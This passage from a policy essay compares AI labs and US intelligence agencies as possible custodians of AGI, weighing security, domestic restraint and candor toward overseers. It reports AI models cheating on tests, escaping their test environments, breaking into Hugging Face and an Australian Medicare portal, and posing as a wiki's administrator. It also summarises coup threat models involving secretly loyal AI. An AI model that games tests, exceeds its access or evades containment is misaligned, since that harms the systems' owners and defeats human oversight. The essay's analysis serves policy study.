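In the best-known incidents at those two companies, outsiders obtained information or access to a model. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach an early version of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, on the day its limited release began. This let the group use the model but did not give them its weights. Contractors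 also figured in the Snowden case and the breach of the FBI's jobs site, so government agencies and AI labs share this weakness.

Insiders are a problem for the labs too. In 2024 prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips. Thiergart says the engineer took more than 500 documents. In October 2026 news outlets reported an alleged attempt to record conversations in an OpenAI meeting room. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who consider the case a reason for AI companies to restrict employees' access to sensitive information. A hidden microphone could pick up research secrets very well, though it would be useless for stealing terabytes of weights.

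Anthropic said in its stock market filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign states and competitors might pressure its employees. A lab that hires quickly and internationally gives impostors many chances to get in, and it has no government investigators to check their backgrounds.

The labs have responded by borrowing people and habits from the agencies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, lists many examples:

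- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, sits on its board.
- OpenAI has put turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces" in its offices and separates public from private meeting rooms.
- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. A former deputy director of the CIA is one of its national security advisers.
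- Meta houses its most advanced AI group in a building that other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

These steps make sense against insiders, but hiring experienced people can't give a lab a separate network or the power to arrest someone. OpenAI hired its FBI veteran in August 2025 but was still vulnerable to state hackers, according to ratings reported in December 2026.

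### Keeping the system in

In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, so it had made them less likely to refuse such tasks and had left off safeguards that apply to its public products. The models guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test and went looking for them. OpenAI's account describes unauthorized actions by running models and does not mention any copying of their weights.

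METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Jackson and Ford (2026) summarize the findings in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) worked together to cheat on the test, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Almost all ran on an unreleased model. The three investigators had six days, could not examine that model and saw data from only part of the period, so the incident may have been larger than they found.

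OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in on July 11. In late May, one team noticed agents gaining forbidden access to the internet. Another team found related evidence on June 27, and an outage on July 5 led to a formal security incident. After the break-in, OpenAI took another week to work out what had happened. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and begun to contain it.

The slow response is the worse failure. Any test environment can have an unknown flaw, but OpenAI had about six weeks to act on the signs. Having made its models more willing to attack would be no defense, because a test environment is of little use if it can't hold models that try to get out.

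OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies.

The agencies have no public record of containing an AI system that tries to escape, but they do have experience with other hazards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have the United States treat AI as it already treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons systems. The government would rank the hazard on a common scale, and independent examiners would check that developers had matching safeguards. Habits like ranking hazards and checking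 safeguards would be valuable in a custodian of AGI.

But the government's record with these hazards is uneven. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for years, believing it was dead. Unlike anthrax, a capable model under test may also look for weaknesses in a laboratory's procedures, as OpenAI found.

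A closer precedent may be Stuxnet, a self-spreading program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. Stuxnet was aimed at that one plant, but by 2010 it had spread to computers in many other countries. If the attribution is right, US agencies have already let dangerous software get loose, even though it could only follow fixed instructions.

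An agency could run AGI on an isolated network, which would keep it from reaching a company like Hugging Face. This advantage would shrink as soon as the agency put the system to work. A system that probes foreign networks, as Mythos reportedly does for the NSA, eventually needs an outside connection. Thiergart believes that no design could indefinitely contain a system far more intelligent than people, and that strong containment would only give people time to find a better solution.

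### Why counting breaches misleads

The number of breaches the public knows about depends on four things:

known breaches = attempts × success rate × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose an agency faces 1,000 serious attempts to break in and 1 percent succeed. It detects five of the 10 breaches, and one becomes public. Over the same period, a lab faces 100 attempts and 5 percent succeed. It detects two of the five breaches and discloses both. The lab has the worse public record and the agency has had more breaches, but an attempt on the agency is only a fifth as likely to succeed.

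The share of attempts that succeed matters most when choosing a custodian of AGI. Attackers pursue valuable targets, so if the weights moved from a lab to the NSA, the best foreign hackers would go after the NSA's copy. The number of attempts a lab faces now is a poor guide to what it would face once it held AGI. The quality of the attempts matters too. States have long used their best people against the CIA and NSA, so an attempt on an agency has probably been more dangerous, on average, than an attempt on a lab.

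The agencies also have many more opportunities to fail. Roughly four million Americans hold or qualify for a security clearance. A lab with 5,000 employees has about one eight-hundredth as many potential insiders, and states have been trying to steal from it for only a few years. One Snowden in a decade among millions of people could reflect better vetting than one spy in a small company. But an agency's AGI project would also be small, so the size of the clearance system would not excuse a loss there.

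The absence of a known theft from OpenAI or Anthropic is weak evidence that none has happened, especially since their defenses reportedly cannot reliably stop a state. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. The agencies' famous losses became known because Snowden went to journalists and the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks published what they had. A foreign intelligence service that copied a lab's weights would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

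The labs' public record on containment is poor partly because they reported some of their models' escapes themselves, though sometimes late. An agency might lawfully classify a similar event, so the agencies' lack of a public record may reflect secrecy, or the fact that they have not built frontier models.

### Who leads

Government agencies are better placed than AI labs to protect the weights from theft by a foreign state. They already have the separate networks, vetted staff and counterintelligence that the strongest defenses need, while reviewers still place the two best-known labs around a level meant to stop criminals and insiders. Confidence in this advantage should be moderate, because it depends on an agency keeping AGI on a classified network built for the purpose. An agency that ran AGI on systems like the FBI's jobs site would have no advantage. Nobody has also shown that a large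 research program can work under the rules of a classified network.

The agencies' advantage in stopping insiders is smaller. They can vet, monitor and prosecute people in ways a company cannot, but their most damaging known losses came from people who had passed the vetting. Their advantage in protecting research secrets is smaller still and quite uncertain, because an agency would need many of the same researchers, who would carry the same knowledge in their heads.

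Neither side has shown that it can contain an AGI. The labs probably have a slight lead, though confidence in this judgment is low, because they employ people who have watched models escape and studied how it happened. An agency that took over the system without those people would have stronger outer defenses but would have to learn the rest of containment from scratch.

One team of testers could produce better evidence by staging a theft and running an escape test at a lab and then on a classified network, with the same budget, time and model in both places.

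## Who is less likely to use AGI against people at home?

The powers an agency uses to catch spies also let it watch everyone else. Phone and internet companies must hand over messages when intelligence agencies lawfully demand them. An agency with AGI could use it to read everything the government already collects, then question, prosecute or detain people because of what the AGI found.

A lab can't arrest anyone, but it has power over the public through information, services and money. Hundreds of millions of people ask chatbots about health, news and politics, and a company could bias the answers without most of them noticing. It could also cut off customers it disliked or pay for election campaigns. An agency can do more harm to any one person, but a lab might influence far more people at once.

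### The rules on each side

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so police usually need a judge's warrant to enter a home or read someone's letters. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) applies a version of this rule to intelligence work. To wiretap someone in the United States, the government must normally persuade the surveillance court that the person is probably working for a foreign power. Such orders, including some for Americans abroad, covered an estimated 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them Americans, according to the annual transparency report of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026).

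Much American spying abroad falls outside FISA and is governed by Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order requires agencies to follow rules approved by the attorney general when they collect, keep or share information about Americans. A president can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

None of this binds a company acting for its own purposes. A lab doesn't need a warrant to examine its users' conversations if its terms of service and privacy law allow it. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so a lab's duties come mainly from its contracts, state laws such as California's, and consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for breaking its privacy promises, but the company writes those promises and can change them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic began training its models on the chats of consumers who didn't opt out.

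The two sets of rules leave a gap where the government buys data from companies. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a suspect's location records from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar records gathered from apps, and agencies have taken the view that they can buy these without a warrant. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it buys records of Americans' internet use. In November 2026 more than 25 advocacy groups asked Congress to close this "data broker loophole", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

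So far, the public has had some protection because purchased data takes a lot of labor to analyze. An agency with an AGI could combine location, shopping and browsing records into a file on every adult in the country, and it is unclear whether current law would forbid this.

### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"), a set of secret programs to disrupt political groups inside the United States. A US Senate Select Committee led by Frank Church, known as the Church Committee, later investigated them. Its staff study, *COINTELPRO* (1976), drew on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents and found that the FBI had approved 2,370 separate actions.

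The first target was the Communist Party. The FBI later added the Socialist Workers Party, white hate groups, "Black Nationalist-Hate Groups" and the New Left, which nobody at the FBI could define except as "more or less an attitude". It applied these categories broadly, listing Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference as a hate group and targeting all of Antioch College, as well as two students who had defended the use of a four-letter word.

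Agents borrowed their methods from wartime work against foreign spies. They tried to break up marriages by sending anonymous letters accusing people of infidelity. They contacted employers to get people fired and had the tax authorities audit a professor to distract him from politics. They also spread false rumors that members of violent groups were police informers. The official in charge of racial intelligence testified that, as far as he knew, nobody had died as a result, and when asked whether that was luck or planning, he said "it just happened that way".

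The FBI's reasons matter as much as its methods for judging restraint. Its officials believed they were protecting the country from subversion and violence. They attributed the first program to Supreme Court rulings that had made it nearly impossible to prosecute Communists for their membership, which led the FBI to act against them in secret instead. The FBI told some attorneys general and, in 1958, the Cabinet about parts of two programs, but it left out the most harmful techniques. It could produce no evidence that anyone outside the FBI knew about the other three. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another that he could not have stopped it.

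The FBI ended COINTELPRO under threat of exposure, after burglars took files from one of its Pennsylvania offices and sent them to newspapers. In the same period, the CIA opened Americans' mail and the NSA kept a watch list that included antiwar activists, although both agencies were supposed to concentrate on foreigners.

This is strong evidence of poor restraint, because the agencies had the means, the motive and little fear of punishment. It is also more than 50 years old. Congress responded with FISA and permanent intelligence committees, and no program like COINTELPRO has come to light since. But large-scale collection returned. Documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had been collecting records of most Americans' phone calls with the surveillance court's secret approval. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorize the program, and Congress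 ended it the same year. There is no public evidence that the NSA used the records against political opponents.

COINTELPRO also required a lot of labor. The FBI carried out 2,370 actions over 15 years, about three a week, and agents had to research the targets, write the letters and get approval from headquarters. An AGI could write a different letter to every member of every protest group in a day.

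### Searches under Section 702

The best recent evidence on the agencies' restraint comes from Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. It lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from US companies without a separate court order for each person. The foreigner must be abroad and likely to have useful intelligence. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 such targets in 2025. Many of them write to Americans, so the agencies get Americans' messages too. The FBI can then search its share of these messages for an American's name or email address without a warrant. Such a search takes little effort, and the American usually never finds out.

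In October 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled that the FBI's procedures for these searches, as the FBI was applying them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment (*FISC Opinion, Oct. 2018*, 2019). An April 2022 ruling by the same court, unsealed in May 2023, revealed that the FBI had used the database improperly about 278,000 times. *Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023) lists some of the people the FBI searched for, including crime victims, suspects in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, and people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd.

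One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department reviewers later found that only eight of the search terms had enough of a foreign link to justify a search. After the Capitol attack, another employee ran 23,132 searches without any sign of foreign involvement. According to the court, nobody read raw intelligence as a result of those searches.

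Most of this looks like carelessness. The Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) reported that the FBI blamed a misunderstanding between its staff and Justice Department lawyers, and said it had already fixed the problems. But a custodian that uses a powerful tool on donors and protesters because it is convenient isn't showing restraint, whatever its intentions. The court had described an "unduly lax" environment in which staff were encouraged to search as much as possible, according to *But the Court Misses the Larger Problem*, by the digital rights group EFF.

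Then the numbers fell sharply:

| Year ending in November | Search terms about Americans that the FBI used |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 278,000 improper searches, because they cover a later period and count each search term once, however often the FBI used it. They also overstate the total in one respect: if agents run 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50.

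The agencies have a substantial reply to their critics. The court learned about the violations largely because government auditors found and reported them. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal reforms into law. Agents must now write down a reason for each search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and with narrow exceptions they can't run a search solely to find evidence of a crime. *Section 702 By The Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, says that reviewers check every counted search about an American and that 98.9 percent comply with the rules. If that rate applied to all the 2025 searches, about 80 broke the rules. The FBI suspends employees' access to the raw data while it reviews their violations. More than half of the 2025 search terms concerned people the FBI was already investigating.

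But the fall may be smaller than it looks. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a critique by a civil liberties group, describes a "filtering" tool that the FBI used to search the collection without counting, explaining or auditing the searches. Justice Department overseers discovered it in August 2024, and the FBI stopped using it in early 2025. According to press reports on a classified March 2026 court opinion, the FBI then used a similar tool, and the NSA and CIA had comparable ones. The true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown. The fall in recorded searches still suggests that rules and audits can change agents' behavior, at least for searches that auditors can see.

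AGI would make this problem much harder. The current safeguards apply when someone searches for a particular American. An AGI could read the entire collection and send an analyst a list of suspicious people without anyone searching for a name. A rule for AGI would have to cover what the system reads and reports, as well as what people ask it.

The legal basis is also unsettled. Congress did not renew Section 702 before it expired on June 12, 2026. Collection continues because the law lets the surveillance court's latest one-year approval, from March 2026, run its full term, which the Brennan Center calculates will end on March 17, 2027. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some Democrats want to renew it through the annual defense bill, although their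 party's incoming majority would probably reform it. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill, or whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The clearest test of a lab's restraint so far was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, with which it had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic banned their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding.

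The Pentagon's position has some merit. Elected governments make the law, and a company that supplies aircraft does not choose their missions. Officials also said that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine the records agencies buy into a picture of anyone's life. The surveillance dispute was therefore largely about the data broker loophole.

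In late February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. It used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the two designations "illegal and baseless" and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

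On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider further reliance on Anthropic's models a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling supports limits on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's main family of models, and on contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering an appeal.

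Anthropic's refusal is good evidence of restraint because the company risked a large contract and a conflict with the government that regulates it. But it also gained something, since its app went to the top of Apple's download chart within days. And the dispute tested only whether Anthropic would let a customer use AI against the public, not what Anthropic would do with its own power.

The episode also counts against the agencies, though less directly. If the San Francisco judge was right, the government punished a company for the conditions it attached, which is itself a use of state power against a domestic critic. However, the Pentagon did not say it planned mass surveillance, and a customer may reasonably object to a supplier's veto.

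OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Critics noticed that the published terms tied the limit on surveillance to existing law, which lets the government buy data. Sam Altman conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A few days later, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data. They also agreed that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service unless the contract was changed again.

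On paper, OpenAI obtained a limit on surveillance similar to the one Anthropic had wanted. The limit's value depends on whether OpenAI could detect a violation inside a classified system and would then end the contract. OpenAI kept control of its safety filters and said engineers with security clearances would stay involved, so it might notice some misuse. But it might be reluctant to end the contract, having just seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

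### How labs treat critics and elections

Labs have been less restrained in using their own power. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticized it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which was supporting an AI safety bill in California. Calvin said OpenAI demanded private communications with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The head of another watchdog, the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know which journalists and congressional offices the group had talked to.

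OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk was funding the groups. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case, so the suspicion had some basis. But some of the requests went well beyond funding, and a senior OpenAI employee wrote publicly that the situation "doesn't seem great". Until 2024, OpenAI also used its exit agreements to pressure departing employees, threatening to take away shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. It dropped the terms after journalists reported them.

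OpenAI's use of subpoenas was much milder than COINTELPRO. Anyone who receives a subpoena can ask a judge to limit it, though a small nonprofit may not be able to afford the lawyers. OpenAI also acted openly enough for its targets to complain. Still, it used an ordinary legal power in a way that could discourage criticism, which makes it harder to assume that a lab with better tools would leave its critics alone.

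The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes most state regulation of AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 for the 2026 midterms. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into groups active in state races.

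Campaign spending is relevant to restraint because it shows that labs and their leaders want to influence who regulates them. It is legal, the law makes much of it public, and it does not involve using an AI system against anyone. But a lab with AGI could pursue the same aim for much less money, for example by having its chatbot subtly favor friendly candidates. Disagreement between the companies is one check on this. Money linked to OpenAI and money from Anthropic supported opposing positions in 2026, and people who distrust one chatbot can use another. If only one organization had AGI, it might face no such rival.

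xAI has shown how easily someone inside a lab can change what a chatbot tells people. In February 2025 users found that its chatbot, Grok, had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change. Users noticed both times because the changes were crude. They would have much more trouble spotting a slight bias in a model's training.

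### Are labs restrained, or just less powerful?

Government agencies have a much worse public record than the labs of using their power against Americans. One reason may be that the labs have had fewer chances. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the FBI has been watching political groups for more than a century.

A short clean record is weak evidence of restraint. Suppose that a restrained custodian has a 2 percent chance each year of committing a serious abuse that becomes public, and an unrestrained one has a 10 percent chance. Someone who initially thinks a lab is equally likely to be either should raise the probability that it is restrained from 50 to about 56 percent after three years without a scandal. Fifty clean years would raise it to about 99 percent. The labs' few years are even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because their systems were much less capable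 for most of that time.

Labs have had some opportunities, though, because they hold enormous numbers of private conversations in which people discuss illnesses, crimes and affairs. There is no public evidence that a leading lab has used these conversations to blackmail or track its critics. That counts only a little in the labs' favor, because fear of being caught and losing customers may explain their good behavior as well as restraint does.

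Labs' promises are also easy to change. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed those words. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Both changes may have been defensible, since democracies need armies, but they show that a usage policy is a weak long-term guarantee.

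The agencies' rules are in some respects harder to change than labs' rules. Only Congress can amend a statute, and only a constitutional amendment or a new interpretation by the courts can change what the Fourth Amendment protects. But a president can change Executive Order 12333 alone, and agencies have repeatedly found ways around limits that nobody outside was monitoring. A lab's restraint gives the public little protection if the government can get what it wants from another lab, and in the dispute over Claude the government found another supplier the same day.

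The evidence suggests, with low confidence, that labs are slightly more restrained than agencies. Anthropic gave up something valuable to keep its models from being used against the public, and no agency is publicly known to have done anything comparable. OpenAI's treatment of its critics shows that labs in general can't be credited with the same restraint. Labs differ from agencies less in character than in how much danger they pose now, because a lab has no police, less reason to monitor dissent, and customers who can leave. All three advantages could shrink if a lab had AGI.

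### How either one could seize power

The most extreme failure of restraint would be using AGI to take over the country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could do this with AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It argues that the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are vulnerable too.

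Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and that a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did that work, a plotter would need far fewer willing people. They identify three ways this could become dangerous.

An AI workforce could obey one leader instead of the law. A president might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow the president's orders, legal or not, and a lab's chief executive might do the same with engineers and security staff. Either replacement would remove people who might otherwise object or report wrongdoing to the press.

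An AI could also have a secret loyalty to someone while appearing to serve everyone else. Lab leaders are well placed to arrange this because they control training. If the military then bought the model and put it in charge of weapons, the model would keep its secret loyalty. An official could try the same thing by controlling a government AGI project or pressuring a few engineers. An AI that helped build its successor might pass the loyalty on, and testers might not find it in either system.

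Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. A lab could keep its best model for internal use and run many copies of it on hacking or political strategy, while the public and the government had only weaker ones. Officials could gain the same advantage by classifying a system and letting only a small group use it. Merging all the labs into one national project would make this easier, since no rival would have a comparable system.

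*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces in a military coup, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances step by step. Military coups and dismantling checks and balances best suit officials, because they already have armies or legal authority. Building new forces suits a lab leader, who has neither, but a lab leader could also stage a military coup if the AI in military systems were secretly loyal to them.

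This is a forecast, and several steps could fail. A plotter would still need machines that can control territory, and the military might refuse to give AI command of weapons. Rivals with similar systems could resist, and the models might refuse to help. But the plan could work without AI replacing every human worker, provided that the people who could stop it either no longer have to be asked or no longer know what is happening. Secrecy kept COINTELPRO hidden from some of the people who could have stopped it, even though the FBI relied on paper files and human agents.

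To use AGI against people at home, a custodian would need to control both the armed forces and how the AI is trained. An official who commands the armed forces doesn't control the training, and a lab leader who does has no armed forces. A government project run by one agency under the president would combine the two. A lab that supplied the whole military with AI could also combine them if nobody outside the lab could inspect the training.

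Some safeguards would work against either kind of plotter. Developers could train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developers themselves. Independent auditors could inspect training data and records for signs that a model has a hidden loyalty. Congress, the courts and rival organizations could have access to systems as capable as the custodian's, so that they could recognize and respond to a plot. Whoever controlled the weights could still try to retrain the model not to refuse, so someone outside the custodian's chain of command would need the power to block changes to it.

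## Who is more honest with overseers?

Overseers outside the custodian can block a dangerous change to an AGI only if they know about it. They may not find out because the custodian says something false, withholds what it knows, or does not know something it should.

### Falsehood, withholding and ignorance

A false statement is the easiest of these failures to prove, but proving it was a lie is much harder because that depends on what the speaker believed. Withholding includes staying silent and telling an overseer late or vaguely. Ignorance is mostly a failure of competence, but it counts against candor when the custodian has assured overseers about something it never checked.

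The remedies differ too. Criminal penalties may deter lies, and reporting deadlines make it harder to withhold information. Neither does much about ignorance, which requires better monitoring or auditors who gather their own evidence.

The dates on which a lab discovered and reported a break-in help to show whether it withheld the news or didn't know. A lab that takes 60 days to discover a break-in and reports it the next day has a monitoring problem. Waiting 60 days after discovery to report it is a candor problem, unless the lab had a good reason to wait.

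### What the agencies told a court and the Senate

For almost three years, the NSA misdescribed its phone records program to the surveillance court that supervised it. In May 2006 the court let the NSA store the records, provided that analysts searched them only for phone numbers with a reasonably suspected link to terrorism. The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers, which its computers compared with each day's new records. It repeatedly told the court that every number on this list had met the same standard. In January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had met that standard.

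Justice Department lawyers noticed the problem at a briefing that month and told the court within about a week. The NSA said that nobody there had a complete technical understanding of the system, and that some staff had thought the court's condition applied only to the stored archive. Judge Reggie Walton called that reading illogical. In a March 2009 order, he wrote that the NSA had broken the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". For about six months afterward, the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search.

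If the NSA's explanation is true, its false statements came from ignorance. That is not very reassuring, because the agency still vouched to a court for a system that none of its own staff fully understood. The custodian of an AGI could easily do the same. In 2011 another judge of the court, John Bates, complained that the government had disclosed three substantial misrepresentations about major collection programs in less than three years. The government deserves some credit for disclosing them. The public saw these rulings only in 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks.

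James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, has less of an excuse. At a public Senate hearing on March 12, 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper replied, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question a day earlier and afterward gave him a chance to correct his answer, which he did not take. In June, newspapers published a court order, leaked by Snowden, for Americans' phone records. Clapper first said he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could. He later wrote to the committee that he had not thought of the phone records program, which is hard to reconcile with his first explanation.

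Clapper's answer misled the public and anyone in Congress who had not read the classified briefings on the program. Wyden knew about the program from those briefings and was not fooled, but he could not contradict Clapper without revealing secrets.

The CIA's conflict with the same committee was worse in one respect, because the agency investigated its own overseers. Senate staff were using computers provided by the CIA to examine its secret detention and torture of terrorism suspects. In January 2014, CIA officers suspected that the staff had obtained an internal review the agency did not want them to have, so they searched the part of the network reserved for the staff. The CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders about the search within days, on January 15. But when Senator Dianne Feinstein publicly accused the CIA over the search in March, Brennan denied that the agency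 had hacked Senate computers, saying "nothing could be further from the truth".

In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the staff's files, and that three of them had lacked candor in interviews. The CIA had also read some of the staff's emails. Brennan apologized to the committee's leaders. A review board he appointed recommended no punishment, and prosecutors charged neither Clapper nor the CIA employees.

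A case from March 2025 is less clear-cut. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the times of planned air strikes on Yemen in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The national security adviser had mistakenly added the editor of The Atlantic to the group, and the magazine reported on the chat. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, then told the Senate Intelligence Committee that nobody had shared classified material in it. The next day The Atlantic published the messages.

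In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general traced the strike details to an email marked secret. Hegseth had the authority to declassify the details and said they did not need classifying. Gabbard's statement to the senators may therefore have been defensible, but it was misleading. Hegseth refused an interview with the inspector general. The investigators had to rely partly on the magazine's copy of the messages.

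### What the labs told their boards and governments

The best-known complaint about a lab's candor came from the lab's own board. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors fired CEO Sam Altman for being "not consistently candid" with them. They said this had hindered their work but gave no examples. Within five days, nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, Altman had been reinstated, and three of the four directors who had fired him were leaving the board.

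Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, gave examples in 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had claimed a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. Toner's examples involve withholding information, while Hagey's, if accurate, is a false statement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders can't judge how well WilmerHale supported them.

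The overseer in the next case was a foreign government. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model researching healthcare costs got into parts of a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The portal was one of four government systems the model reached. OpenAI says it discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing its models' past activity after the Hugging Face break-in. On September 10 it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, which administers Medicare, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

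The delay lasted 84 days. OpenAI did not know what its model had done for roughly the first 58, then knew for roughly 26 without telling the Australian government. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating first, which is a believable reason for a few days' silence but a poor one for nearly four weeks, since the owner of a breached system needs to start its own investigation. OpenAI now says it should have shared its early findings. In early September, Altman also met Australia's acting prime minister, who says Altman did not bring up the breach.

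The Australian government was slow as well. Its staff read the email on September 11, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes emails and texts that show government delays. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken too long.

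The two sides still disagreed about what had happened. OpenAI said its model had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), Albanese said the model had also written files to a government server, which investigators were still examining. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

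OpenAI may have waited longer in another case. Its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. From late May, one of them posed as the site's administrator. The story became public in early September. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about it for many months.

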